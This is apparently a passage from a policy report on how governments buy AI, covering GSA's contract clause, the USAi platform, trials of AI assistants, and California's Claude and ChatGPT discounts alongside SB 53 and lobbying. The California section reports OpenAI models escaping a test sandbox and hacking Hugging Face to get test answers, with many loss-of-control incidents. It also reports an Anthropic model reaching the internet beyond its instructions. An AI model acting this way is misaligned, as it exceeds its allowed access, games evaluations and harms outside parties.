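GSA had received more than 75 comments on the June draft by the August deadline, and many were about this question. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes Palantir calling it "irrational" to hold a platform company responsible for a model that someone else built. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to make one for the whole government. Nvidia complained about the opposite case, in which a company that publishes an open model would have duties toward a government whose data it never sees.

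GSA largely accepted Nvidia's point, and the October clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. GSA gave Palantir less. The main contractor remains responsible, but it only has to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors and need not guarantee their conduct. GSA also capped one of the larger financial risks. If it ends an order because of a supplier's breach, the supplier pays at most 25 percent of the order's value toward the cost of removing the product.

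A GSA spokesperson said the agency had listened to comments in order to "reduce duplicative compliance burdens" and make the clause more workable commercially. The agency did grant the coalition's requests for a fixed cap on removal costs and a softer standard for truthfulness. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, saw "many improvements" but said parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

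### Did GSA fix the clause?

In March, Tillipman thought that GSA had found real gaps but put too much into one document to fill them. Agencies needed limits on data use, rights to test and a way to leave, but GSA had combined these with demands about ideology, foreign components and refusals, all of which suppliers would fight. She wrote that the best defence of the draft was that most agencies lack the expertise to negotiate such terms themselves, so a strong default might be their only protection.

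By that standard, the October clause is a clear improvement. GSA dropped or softened the provisions least related to protecting a buyer and kept the data rules. The clause's test for usage context is almost the same as the one Tillipman proposed at a public listening session in July. She suggested asking whether information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could work that out by combining many records.

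The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a change to GSA's buying rules that applies until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers must include the clause in new contracts but can choose whether to add it to existing ones. Some discounted AI could therefore be left uncovered, because GSA has sold it through resellers' existing contracts.

GSA planned to close the gap through an update to all Multiple Award Schedule contracts, scheduled for 6 November. Companies get 60 days to accept such an update, and in the spring Bradley advised them to use that time to negotiate. The March draft also let the two sides change the data and portability terms for individual orders. A large developer could therefore bargain for weaker limits with an agency that badly wants its product. The protection will depend partly on how often agencies agree to weaker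 limits.

### USAi, from free trial to paid service

GSA launched USAi in August 2025, the same month as the first one-dollar deals. It has a chat tool with a choice of models, a console where managers can see how staff use AI, and an API that connects an agency's own software to several developers' models. GSA had learned from early prototypes that employees wanted all three, according to the U.S. Digital Corps' *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*. Agencies had also worried about giving commercial suppliers too much control over their data.

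USAi was free at first so that agencies could experiment. In April 2026, Nextgov's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* reported that this would end, and on 1 September GSA changed its website to show a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs". Agencies pay GSA for running the platform, and they also cover the developers' charges for the tokens they use. GSA still hadn't published the size of the fee in late November. USAi's website said the free trial was over and that GSA was still working out the rates.

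Agencies that built tools on USAi were therefore in much the same position as those that had signed up for ChatGPT for a dollar, although GSA only wants to recover its costs. In MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027*, GSA's Zach Whitman said the trial was meant to show what agencies got out of the platform and how large a team GSA would need to support it.

The fee could still be good value. In the earlier invented example, switching costs let a supplier charge up to $50 per user per year more than a rival. If USAi halved those costs, the supplier could charge at most $25 more. An annual platform fee of up to $25 per user would then be worth paying for the bargaining power alone, but only if the supplier would otherwise have charged the full $50 extra.

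### What a shared platform makes replaceable

USAi makes the contract, the login and the connection to the model easier to replace. An employee who dislikes Claude's summary can try another model in the same window, and a programmer can send the same request to another developer's model without writing a new connection. The agency doesn't have to go through a new purchasing process or train employees on a new interface.

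This could also help an overseer. An FTC lawyer working on a case about OpenAI could avoid ChatGPT by choosing another model on the platform. Even if she used ChatGPT, OpenAI might see only a request from GSA's platform, mixed with requests from many other agencies. This is an inference from how such platforms usually work, and it would be wrong if GSA told OpenAI which agency sent each request. GSA would presumably hold the activity records instead, so an independent regulator would be trusting another part of the government with information about its investigations.

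A shared platform also makes it easier to remove a model, regardless of who wants it removed. GSA could cut off every USAi user's access to Claude in one step, as it did after the president's order in February.

Agents are much harder to replace. Suppose a benefits office has built an agent on Claude that reads claims and drafts decisions. A programmer might be able to switch it to Gemini through USAi's API by changing one line. But the office tuned the agent's instructions to Claude, and they may not work as well with Gemini.

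The office would have to test the agent again on old claims whose correct outcome it knows. In a hypothetical example, Claude gets 97 percent right and Gemini gets 91 percent at first. If the office handles 10,000 claims a month, switching to Gemini would produce 600 more wrong drafts every month until someone fixed the instructions. Good test cases are therefore a very useful protection against lock-in, because the office can use them to find what is wrong with the new model and judge when it is ready, instead of learning about errors from complaints.

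The agency also needs the right to keep the agent when it leaves a supplier. Under GSA's drafts, the government would own workflows that a supplier builds specifically for it, and the June version required suppliers to provide tools for moving them. The contractors' coalition wanted GSA to leave out contractors' independently developed agents, workflow templates and "agentic harnesses", the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its steps.

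It is fair for a contractor to keep a general tool it sells to many customers. But the benefits office could end up owning its instructions and claims data while having to leave behind the software that makes them work together. It would be much easier to ask about this before the contractor starts building than after the office has come to rely on the agent.

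## What government trials of AI assistants found

Several governments have tried to measure what their staff gain from AI assistants, usually by asking them how much time they saved. Most of the trials took place in 2024 and early 2025 and used much weaker models than agencies can buy now. The trials tested ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot at ordinary prices, so they are evidence about the benefits of such products but not about the one-dollar deals.

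### Early trials in Pennsylvania and Britain

Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT Enterprise to 175 state employees between March 2024 and March 2025. In an exit survey, they estimated that it saved them an average of 95 minutes a day, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025). They also said they used it for 35 minutes a day. If they spent no other time on those tasks, these estimates imply that they worked almost four times as fast as they would have without it.

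The participants were volunteers, only 136 of them gave feedback, and the state warns that they weren't representative of its workforce. Nearly half said they used ChatGPT only occasionally, which is hard to reconcile with saving an hour and a half every day, though they may have meant only the days when they used it.

A piece of finished work from the pilot is more convincing because an outsider can check it. Pennsylvania's IT contractors had to comply with 93 policies that ran to more than 500 pages, and staff used ChatGPT to help consolidate them into 34. Nobody knows how long this would have taken without ChatGPT. A similar pilot in North Carolina again relied on surveys, and the NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports an average saving of 30 to 60 minutes a day or more.

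The UK government ran a much larger trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot in the last three months of 2024, with 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that staff saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Staff chose from ranges of time, and the researchers averaged the midpoints, counting "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. About 17 percent of respondents noticed no clear saving.

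Only 7,115 people, about 36 percent of those with licences, answered the survey, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Of those who answered, 2 percent had never used it, while usage records suggest that about 20 percent of all licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't answer had saved no time, the average for all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes. The true average is probably between 9 minutes and the respondents' average of 26, provided that they judged their own savings correctly.

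The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, had reason to doubt that they did. Its own study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), covered 1,000 licence holders, about 30 percent of them picked at random. The department asked them to record everything they used Copilot for during one week in a diary. It got 300 usable diaries, but 82 percent came from volunteers, so the random selection helped less than it might have.

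People recorded in the diary whether they had used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task at all without it. The department counted the time as a loss if they had thrown the output away or had done the task only because they had Copilot. This adjustment reduced the average saving from brainstorming from 2.1 hours per task to half an hour, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours from generating images into a loss of half an hour. Drafting documents still saved 1.3 hours. The adjustment may be too harsh, since an official who brainstorms only because Copilot makes it easy might end up with a better policy.

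The department also watched six people do short tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. An analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
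| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

So few people took part that one unusually skilled participant could change any row of this table. Still, the Excel result is a reason to be cautious about surveys. Staff reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them more than half an hour per data-analysis task, but in the test, Copilot users were slower and made more mistakes.

The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. However, the department wasn't mainly looking for productivity gains and collected little data on them, so it may have missed some.

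In an Australian trial of Copilot, some civil servants worried about lock-in as the public service came to depend on the product, even though they had found it useful only for certain tasks. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* records this concern and draws on contributions from more than 2,000 people in over 50 agencies.

### Evidence published in 2026

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions published a better-designed study, *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, in January 2026, although the trial had begun in October 2024. The researchers compared survey answers from 1,716 Copilot users with those of 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, they estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

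That estimate depends heavily on an adjustment for people's interest in AI, without which the saving was only 10 to 12 minutes. It is surprising that the adjustment raised the estimate, because enthusiasts tend to exaggerate what a tool does for them, and correcting for that should lower it. The researchers suggest that people who are keen on AI would spend longer on these tasks anyway, for example because they like refining their emails. This is possible but hard to check, because staff got their licences by volunteering or being nominated by a colleague, and nobody had measured how they spent their time beforehand.

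The meaning of the 19-minute figure is also unclear. It matches the average of the savings on eight kinds of task, such as searching for information (26 minutes) and writing emails (25 minutes). Together, the eight savings come to more than two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe. The study is good evidence that users thought Copilot helped them, but much weaker evidence of how many minutes they saved.

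Governments are expanding their use of AI assistants after trials. Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, writes that England's health service is giving Copilot to half a million people after a trial with 30,000 staff reported a saving of 43 minutes a day.

GSA has claimed larger totals for its own staff. Its deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, said in June that 70 percent of staff used AI regularly, up from 15 percent in early 2025, and that this equated to about 400,000 hours of automation. He attributed another 500,000 hours to employees who had identified work that GSA could drop or improve. Nextgov's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026) gives no method for either total. The second probably shouldn't count as a benefit of AI, since an office can stop doing unneeded work without it. GSA also promotes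 the discounted deals, so it has an interest in good results.

US auditors have mostly counted uses of AI rather than measured what agencies gained from them. GAO (2025) found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 to 282 in a year. FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports 3,611 uses of AI of all kinds at 56 agencies in 2025.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases by GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases. An agency that doesn't do this will find it hard to judge whether a product was worth the money or which contract terms to ask for next time.

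Suppliers also publish results. Anthropic says that 71 percent of 34 developers in Utah, or about 24 people, reported saving 20 or more hours. The sample is small, AI is especially useful in programming, and Anthropic is unlikely to have advertised a disappointing result. Because programmers leave a record of their work, Utah could check the claim by comparing how much working code the developers produced before and after they began using AI.

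### From minutes saved to staff capacity

Saving staff time does not necessarily increase output. If a caseworker finishes a letter 20 minutes sooner and it then waits a week for a supervisor's signature, the claimant gets it no earlier. Staff may also spend some of the saved time checking the assistant's work for mistakes. Interviewees at the UK business department said they used the time saved for more strategic work, training or a walk at lunchtime.

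Suppose an overseer has 100 investigators who each work 7.5 hours a day. If an assistant saves each of them 26 minutes a day, it frees about 43 hours in total, the working time of nearly six people. If it saves 9 minutes, the low estimate from the UK trial, it frees 15 hours, the working time of two people. If only half of the freed time goes into investigations, the overseer gains the equivalent of one to three investigators.

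Even one extra investigator would be a good return. If an investigator costs $150,000 a year, the overseer gains at least that much, while 100 ChatGPT licences at the old federal price of $191 each would cost $19,100. Training adds to the cost. Pennsylvania paid $108,000 for its pilot, including training and support (Spotlight PA, 2025), or about $617 per participant. At that rate, the overseer would pay $61,700 to cover 100 people.

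On these assumptions, the assistant would be worth buying at full price. The calculation leaves out the cost of errors, which could be high if an investigator relied on a summary that missed the most important document.

A department could measure output directly by giving an assistant to a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers and counting the correct decisions each half makes in a month. This would avoid most of the problems with the surveys, because the result wouldn't depend on whether caseworkers liked the assistant or how much time they thought it saved.

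### What is known about overseers' own use

None of these trials measured the work of a body that oversees frontier developers. The UK's cross-government trial came closest, because it included the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the country's AI testing institute. But the results are broken down mainly by profession and grade, so they don't show whether the institute's staff took part or gained anything.

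US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) drew on these and found that use was concentrated in a handful of large agencies, while the FTC and the federal testing centre are small. GAO's audit included the Commerce Department, the testing centre's parent, but mainly covered work that NIST leads for the whole government, so it provides no evidence about which assistants the centre's testers use.

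The inventories may also be incomplete. While GAO was choosing purchases to study, officials at one agency told it about a recent use of AI that wasn't in the public inventory. For the Pentagon, GAO had to consult a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. The public is therefore unlikely to learn from an inventory how the NSA uses Mythos or any other model.

Even a complete inventory might not show whether FTC lawyers used ChatGPT in the investigation of OpenAI. If the FTC's entry were as brief as the International Trade Commission's entry for Copilot, it would show only that the lawyers had ChatGPT.

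There is no good evidence here on whether any overseer uses a developer's assistant to examine that same developer. An inventory could settle this if it listed the supplier and the type of case.

### The adoption-gap argument

A government that hardly uses AI may endanger oversight more than one that depends on AI suppliers. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US government is falling behind the private sector in using AI and that the gap will probably widen. Companies that use AI well earn money and gain experience, which help them use it even better, and they may also get the best models first.

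Regulators with the same staff and old tools would then have to follow companies that act faster and make more complicated decisions. Developers could end up regulating themselves because nobody in government could keep up with them. Vaintrob also worries that a crisis might force a slow government to adopt AI in a hurry. By then it might have fewer suppliers to choose from, and it would have less bargaining power and less time to test what it bought.

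Vaintrob warns that relying more on AI could weaken oversight of AI companies, particularly if the market becomes concentrated. One of the paper's proposals is to separate the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it.

The overall gap in AI use between government and the private sector may be closing. Gallup finds that federal and state workers have taken up AI rapidly over two years, though the public sector still lags behind the leading private industries. But an agency that oversees frontier developers has to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and an FTC that used AI as much as the average bank would still be far behind them.

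### Would cheap assistants close the gap?

General assistants suit some of an overseer's work, such as summarising the 30,000 pages an FTC lawyer might receive from a company. In a small test at the UK business department, Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in less than a third of the usual time.

However, legal and policy staff in the same department found Copilot less useful because their work depends on exact wording and context. One participant in Pennsylvania's pilot said ChatGPT's answers on legal issues were "almost never correct" and that it had cited cases that didn't exist. An FTC lawyer would probably get much more out of today's models, but she would still have to check every case they cited.

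More time for office work may not be what overseers need most. If assistants saved each employee at the testing centre 26 minutes a day and none of that time was wasted, the centre's capacity would grow by roughly 6 percent, equivalent to raising its budget from $10 million to $10.6 million. Matching its British counterpart would take about $80 million.

AI agents that write and run tests could help the centre far more than a chatbot does, and trials of 2024 assistants can't show how much more. But even an excellent agent wouldn't give the centre the power to delay a release, or make an unwilling government use the powers it already has.

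Agencies can sometimes get better terms without a long delay. Settling a second-year price in 2025, for example, would probably have taken a few weeks at most. Waiting for GSA's data clause of October 2026 would have been a much greater sacrifice, because agencies would have gone without the one-dollar products for 14 months.

Vaintrob recommends standard contract terms to speed up purchases, and GAO makes a similar point about agencies sharing lessons with each other. If Veterans Affairs has already negotiated a good clause on data rights, Homeland Security shouldn't have to write its own. All four agencies in GAO's audit agreed to start collecting such lessons.

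An agency that oversees AI developers has more reason than most to wait for good terms. If the FTC waited three months, its lawyers would draft letters more slowly in the meantime, which would do fairly little harm. OpenAI could do more harm by learning from usage records when to expect the agency's next set of questions.

It is also doubtful that price was the main obstacle to adoption. In a survey published by Google Cloud, 75 percent of respondents at federal agencies cited budget constraints, while 41 percent cited old computer systems and 37 percent cited skills gaps. Google presented its discounted Gemini offer as the remedy, so it had an interest in this result. The budget constraints may also have reflected the cost of integration rather than the licence fee. Vaintrob lists funding as one of several causes, along with a shortage of technical staff, slow procurement, legal requirements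 and weak rewards for officials who try something new.

The trials suggest that these other causes matter a good deal. At the UK business department, only about 30 percent of licence holders used Copilot on a typical working day, and the average user took about one action a day. Pennsylvania's participants blamed inaccurate answers, old habits and a lack of time to learn. The state had already paid, so they had no reason to mention the price, but their answers show that people who get an assistant for free may still not use it much.

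Low prices helped make AI available to millions of federal employees within months, and an overseer with no money for licences could have benefited like any other agency. But agencies also need people who can deploy the tools. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, had 126 active uses of AI in summer 2025, but it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI to staff cuts. According to GAO findings cited by FedTech, this had weakened its capacity to build and deploy such tools.

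## California as customer and regulator, and the evidence on lobbying

In California, a state agency has used a product made by a company it oversees. Since January 2026, the largest AI developers have had to report serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. By June, Cal OES was also using Anthropic's Claude to help find and fix security flaws in state software.

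### Half price for state and local agencies

Governor Gavin Newsom announced a deal with Anthropic on 29 June 2026. State agencies, cities and counties can buy Claude at 50 percent off the price per user, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership, providing Anthropic tools to state agencies* (2026). Anthropic also promised free training, technical help and advice from its developers on agencies' workflows.

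Neither the governor's office nor the California Department of Technology, in its *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026), said how long the discount would last or who had signed the agreement. The governor's announcement praises SB 53, California's frontier AI law, a few paragraphs after it describes the discount, but it doesn't discuss whether buying from Anthropic might conflict with regulating it. StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic’s AI tools at half price* reports the state's assurance that agencies remain responsible for accuracy, transparency and privacy when they use Claude.

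The California Department of Technology had invited companies to offer AI products at "prenegotiated discounts" in its *Statewide IT Shared Services for Enterprise GenAI Tools*. Large customers routinely ask for discounts, and half price is still far more than a dollar for a whole department. State bodies also had other options. A year earlier, the department's *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* (2025) told them they could buy ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude through existing contracts.

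The discount contracts are meant for low-risk office work, such as drafting and summarising. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* requires agencies that answer to the governor to assess the risk before they buy. If an agency rates its planned use as low-risk, it keeps the assessment in its own files and goes ahead. The department reviews only the riskier plans. It only encourages local governments and other state bodies to do their own assessments.

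This procedure has no separate step for cases where the purchasing agency also regulates the supplier. Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules probably wouldn't cover those cases, because they mostly concern officials' personal finances, and nobody at Cal OES gains financially when the office pays less for Claude.

*OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the state on 4 December. The agreement gave California's agencies the same half-price terms that OpenAI had been offering state and local governments nationwide since September, so California received no special discount.

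### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

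Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that a large developer must publish a safety framework covering how it follows national and international standards, protects the weights of unreleased models and governs its own use of its models. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a reason, within 30 days, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments and describes what outside evaluators did. The company can redact trade secrets but must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

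Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers send Cal OES a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if people are in imminent danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may share them with the governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies.

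The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. For a company with billions in revenue, that is less than 0.1 percent of annual sales, whereas the EU's maximum fine is at least 3 percent. The law also protects employees who report dangers and lets them sue if their employer retaliates.

The reporting duty has a large gap. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI's models broke out of a closed testing environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. The models were apparently trying to get the answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might have. California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, because it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone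 or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes this kind of safety evaluation.

### Which of the law's offices use Claude

| Office | Role under SB 53 | Publicly reported use of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Receives incident reports and confidential risk summaries | Scanning and patching state software |
| Department of Technology | Advises the Legislature on which models and developers the law should cover | Scanning and patching state software; it also runs the discount contracts |
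| Attorney General | Enforces the law in court | None |

Cal OES doesn't seem to depend on Claude for its work under SB 53. It could receive reports through a web form and have someone read them without AI. Losing Claude might slow the repair of security flaws, but the state could buy another company's model for that.

Cal OES may not have paid much for Claude either. In June, Anthropic launched a $15 million programme that gives state and local governments free Claude credits and other help with cybersecurity. StateScoop reports that California and Texas were the first states to join. Cal OES might have been using these credits or paying the normal price. Either way, when the governor's office announced the discount, it said Cal OES was already using Claude, so the discount can't have prompted that use.

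Confidentiality is a more practical concern. Suppose OpenAI sends Cal OES a summary of the dangers of an unreleased model, and an official pastes it into Anthropic's Claude to shorten it. A rival's service would then have processed one of OpenAI's most sensitive documents. Even if nobody at Anthropic saw it, OpenAI might put less in its next summary, and the state would learn less. There is no report of this happening. Cal OES could prevent it with a simple rule against staff putting developers' reports into any developer's model.

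The Department of Technology has the most awkward combination of roles, because it wants agencies to buy AI through its contracts and must also advise lawmakers on the reach of SB 53. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers before the final vote, describes the advisory role as guidance on "refining the scope over time". The law requires the first recommendations by 1 January 2027. Adjusting the $500 million revenue threshold could hardly exempt Anthropic, whose revenue is far above it. But the department could recommend a definition of "frontier model" that leaves out some of the models Anthropic sells.

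### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served it with a subpoena on 30 September. He sued the company on 16 November. Eighteen days later, the state agreed to buy ChatGPT at a discount.

The suit is over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them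 in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the state had singled out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press).

The front page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The state apparently hasn't announced any penalty under SB 53. Under the unfair competition law, Bonta can seek $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and he has sued two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would come to about $400,000. It might instead count each customer OpenAI misled, which could make the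 total far larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Probably the most important remedy he seeks is a court order that would make OpenAI change how it tests models.

The sequence is evidence that a state may act against a company even when its agencies want the company's product. OpenAI had been offering half-price ChatGPT to state governments for more than a month when Bonta sued, and the state still signed the December agreement after the lawsuit. However, California's voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so Bonta doesn't have to protect the governor's purchasing plans. His suit is much weaker evidence of how Cal OES or the Department of Technology would behave, since both answer to the governor.

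The difference in harm is enough to explain why Bonta sued OpenAI, which had no California discount at the time, and not Anthropic, which did. Anthropic had also disclosed a containment failure. In April a researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message, and the model went further than asked by finding a way onto the wider internet. But that model had been told to escape, and KQED reports no attack on another company. A better test of whether the discount affected enforcement would be a case in which Claude hacked an outside company and the state did nothing.

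### What the companies said about the bill

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, nine months before its discount deal. It would have preferred federal rules but didn't want to wait for them. OpenAI opposed regulating frontier AI state by state. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, argued that America does best with "clear, nationwide rules" on matters of competitiveness and national security.

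A month before the endorsement, OpenAI had written to Newsom proposing that California treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI, the US testing centre. Voluntary tests that OpenAI could stop at any time might then have replaced duties that California could enforce.

The company that supported the law and the one that wanted a way around it both ended up selling to California at half price, so it is hard to see either discount as a reward for a company's position on regulation or as a way of changing it.

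Newsom had taken Anthropic's side in public before the deal. On 30 March 2026, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, he signed an executive order under which California reviews any federal supply-chain-risk designation and decides for itself whether to do business with the designated company, Newsday reported. The order may have made the June agreement easier. The discount is unlikely to have motivated the order, because the order came first and Newsom, a Democrat who often fights with President Trump, already had reason to oppose the Pentagon's decision.

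Semafor's *Gavin Newsom treads the line* (2026) describes a broader conflict. Newsom announced the Anthropic deal around the same time as a plan to track jobs lost to AI, and he doesn't want to alienate powerful companies and donors before a likely run for president in 2028. If he is lenient with AI companies, his ambitions would explain it at least as well as the price of Claude.

### How sales could lead to influence

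A sale might help a developer by giving it regular access to officials. Anthropic's developers advise California's agencies on how to use Claude, which will involve meeting the state's technology staff. A consumer group that wants a stricter SB 53 has no such reason to meet them. Some of the Department of Technology staff in these meetings may also help write the advice to the Legislature, or work near those who do.

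But developers can get access to officials without selling anything, because regulators have to talk to the companies they regulate. Bonta's office had negotiated with OpenAI over its conversion to a for-profit company, and it questioned the company again before suing it. Sales would add friendlier meetings with other officials, where the company is there to help.

Goodwill is harder to observe. The Department of Motor Vehicles uses Claude to improve customer service and shorten waits. If this works, officials will probably think well of Anthropic, and they may be slower to believe that its next model is dangerous. Their good opinion may be deserved, so it isn't evidence of anything improper. Politicians who have announced a "partnership" also have a reason to avoid embarrassing their partner. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the permanent staff's opinions will matter for longer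 than his.

A developer can also use the government's reliance on its product as an argument against regulation. For example, it might tell legislators that a proposed safety rule would force it to withdraw a model that helps process Medicaid claims. When OpenAI announced its California deal, it pointed to Minnesota, where linguists use ChatGPT to draft translations and then check them. Work that used to take weeks there now takes less than 48 hours. The same example would work well in testimony against a bill. The argument might even be fair, since lawmakers ought to know what the public would lose under a rule.

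Lobbying that cites a developer's government customers should be the easiest kind of influence to detect, because the company has to make the argument to somebody, often at a public hearing. Lehane's quoted argument against state rules was about competitiveness and national security, and OpenAI made it before it had a statewide agreement with California. If developers start listing the agencies that would lose service under a bill, that will show they are using government sales as a lobbying tool, but not whether the argument changes any votes.

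### Lobbying and political money

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, up from about $1.8 million and $0.7 million respectively in 2024. These amounts cover only federal lobbying, so they leave out any effort to change SB 53.

Election spending is much larger. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, and its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a frontier AI bill. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

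A discount is a modest gift compared with election spending. If 10,000 Californian employees used Claude at a normal price of $20 a month, a half-price deal would save the state $1.2 million a year, and Anthropic would still receive $1.2 million. A company that wanted to influence elections could do so more directly by spending $20 million on them. A legislator who fears a well-funded opponent also has a more immediate reason to vote against a bill than one whose state agencies get discounted AI.

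The history of California's own law suggests that companies can shape regulation without discounts. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, arguing that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He signed SB 53 the following year, after its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, softened it to overcome industry opposition. Both decisions came before California's discount deals. Wiener still thinks the law is strong, and told KQED he had worked hard to write a meaningful bill that the governor would sign.

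Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asking what regulatory capture might look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, or to rules that served some goals at the expense of others.

| Channel of influence | Experts who identified it (of 17) |
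|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, or steering which issues get attention | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that reaches policymakers | 9 |
| Officials' deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Selling to the government could strengthen several of these channels, though it is not one of them. For instance, a supplier's engineers can influence what officials know about AI, and an official who admires Claude may defer to the company that built it.

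The study's 17 experts are too few to represent the field, and its counts show how many of them mentioned a channel, not how well it works. If 15 people mention agenda-setting and seven mention the media, agenda-setting may just be easier to notice. The interviews also took place before the one-dollar deals, so the experts had less reason to think about sales. To measure any channel's effect, researchers would have to follow particular bills and rules and find out why officials changed them.

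### Has a discount changed a regulatory decision?

There is no good evidence that a discount has changed a regulatory decision in California. The most important decisions so far, the veto of SB 1047 and the softening of SB 53, came too early for a discount to have influenced them. Attorney General Rob Bonta also sued a company that was offering the state half-price AI.

This is weak evidence about the future, because the offices with the closest ties to Anthropic have hardly had to make a difficult decision yet. They will have to make more of them. The Department of Technology has recommendations to make, and SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own if it judges the two equivalent. OpenAI asked for something similar in 2025. If Cal OES accepted a federal standard that was clearly weaker, that decision would need explaining.

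A changed draft would be the most convincing evidence. Suppose the Department of Technology's staff first recommended that SB 53 cover incidents during safety tests, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Suppose also that Anthropic then objected at a meeting about its contract, and the final version left the recommendation out. Emails in which officials worried about losing the discount would make the link fairly clear. If officials had instead discussed whether the recommendation would discourage companies from testing their models, Anthropic might have persuaded them with a reasonable argument.

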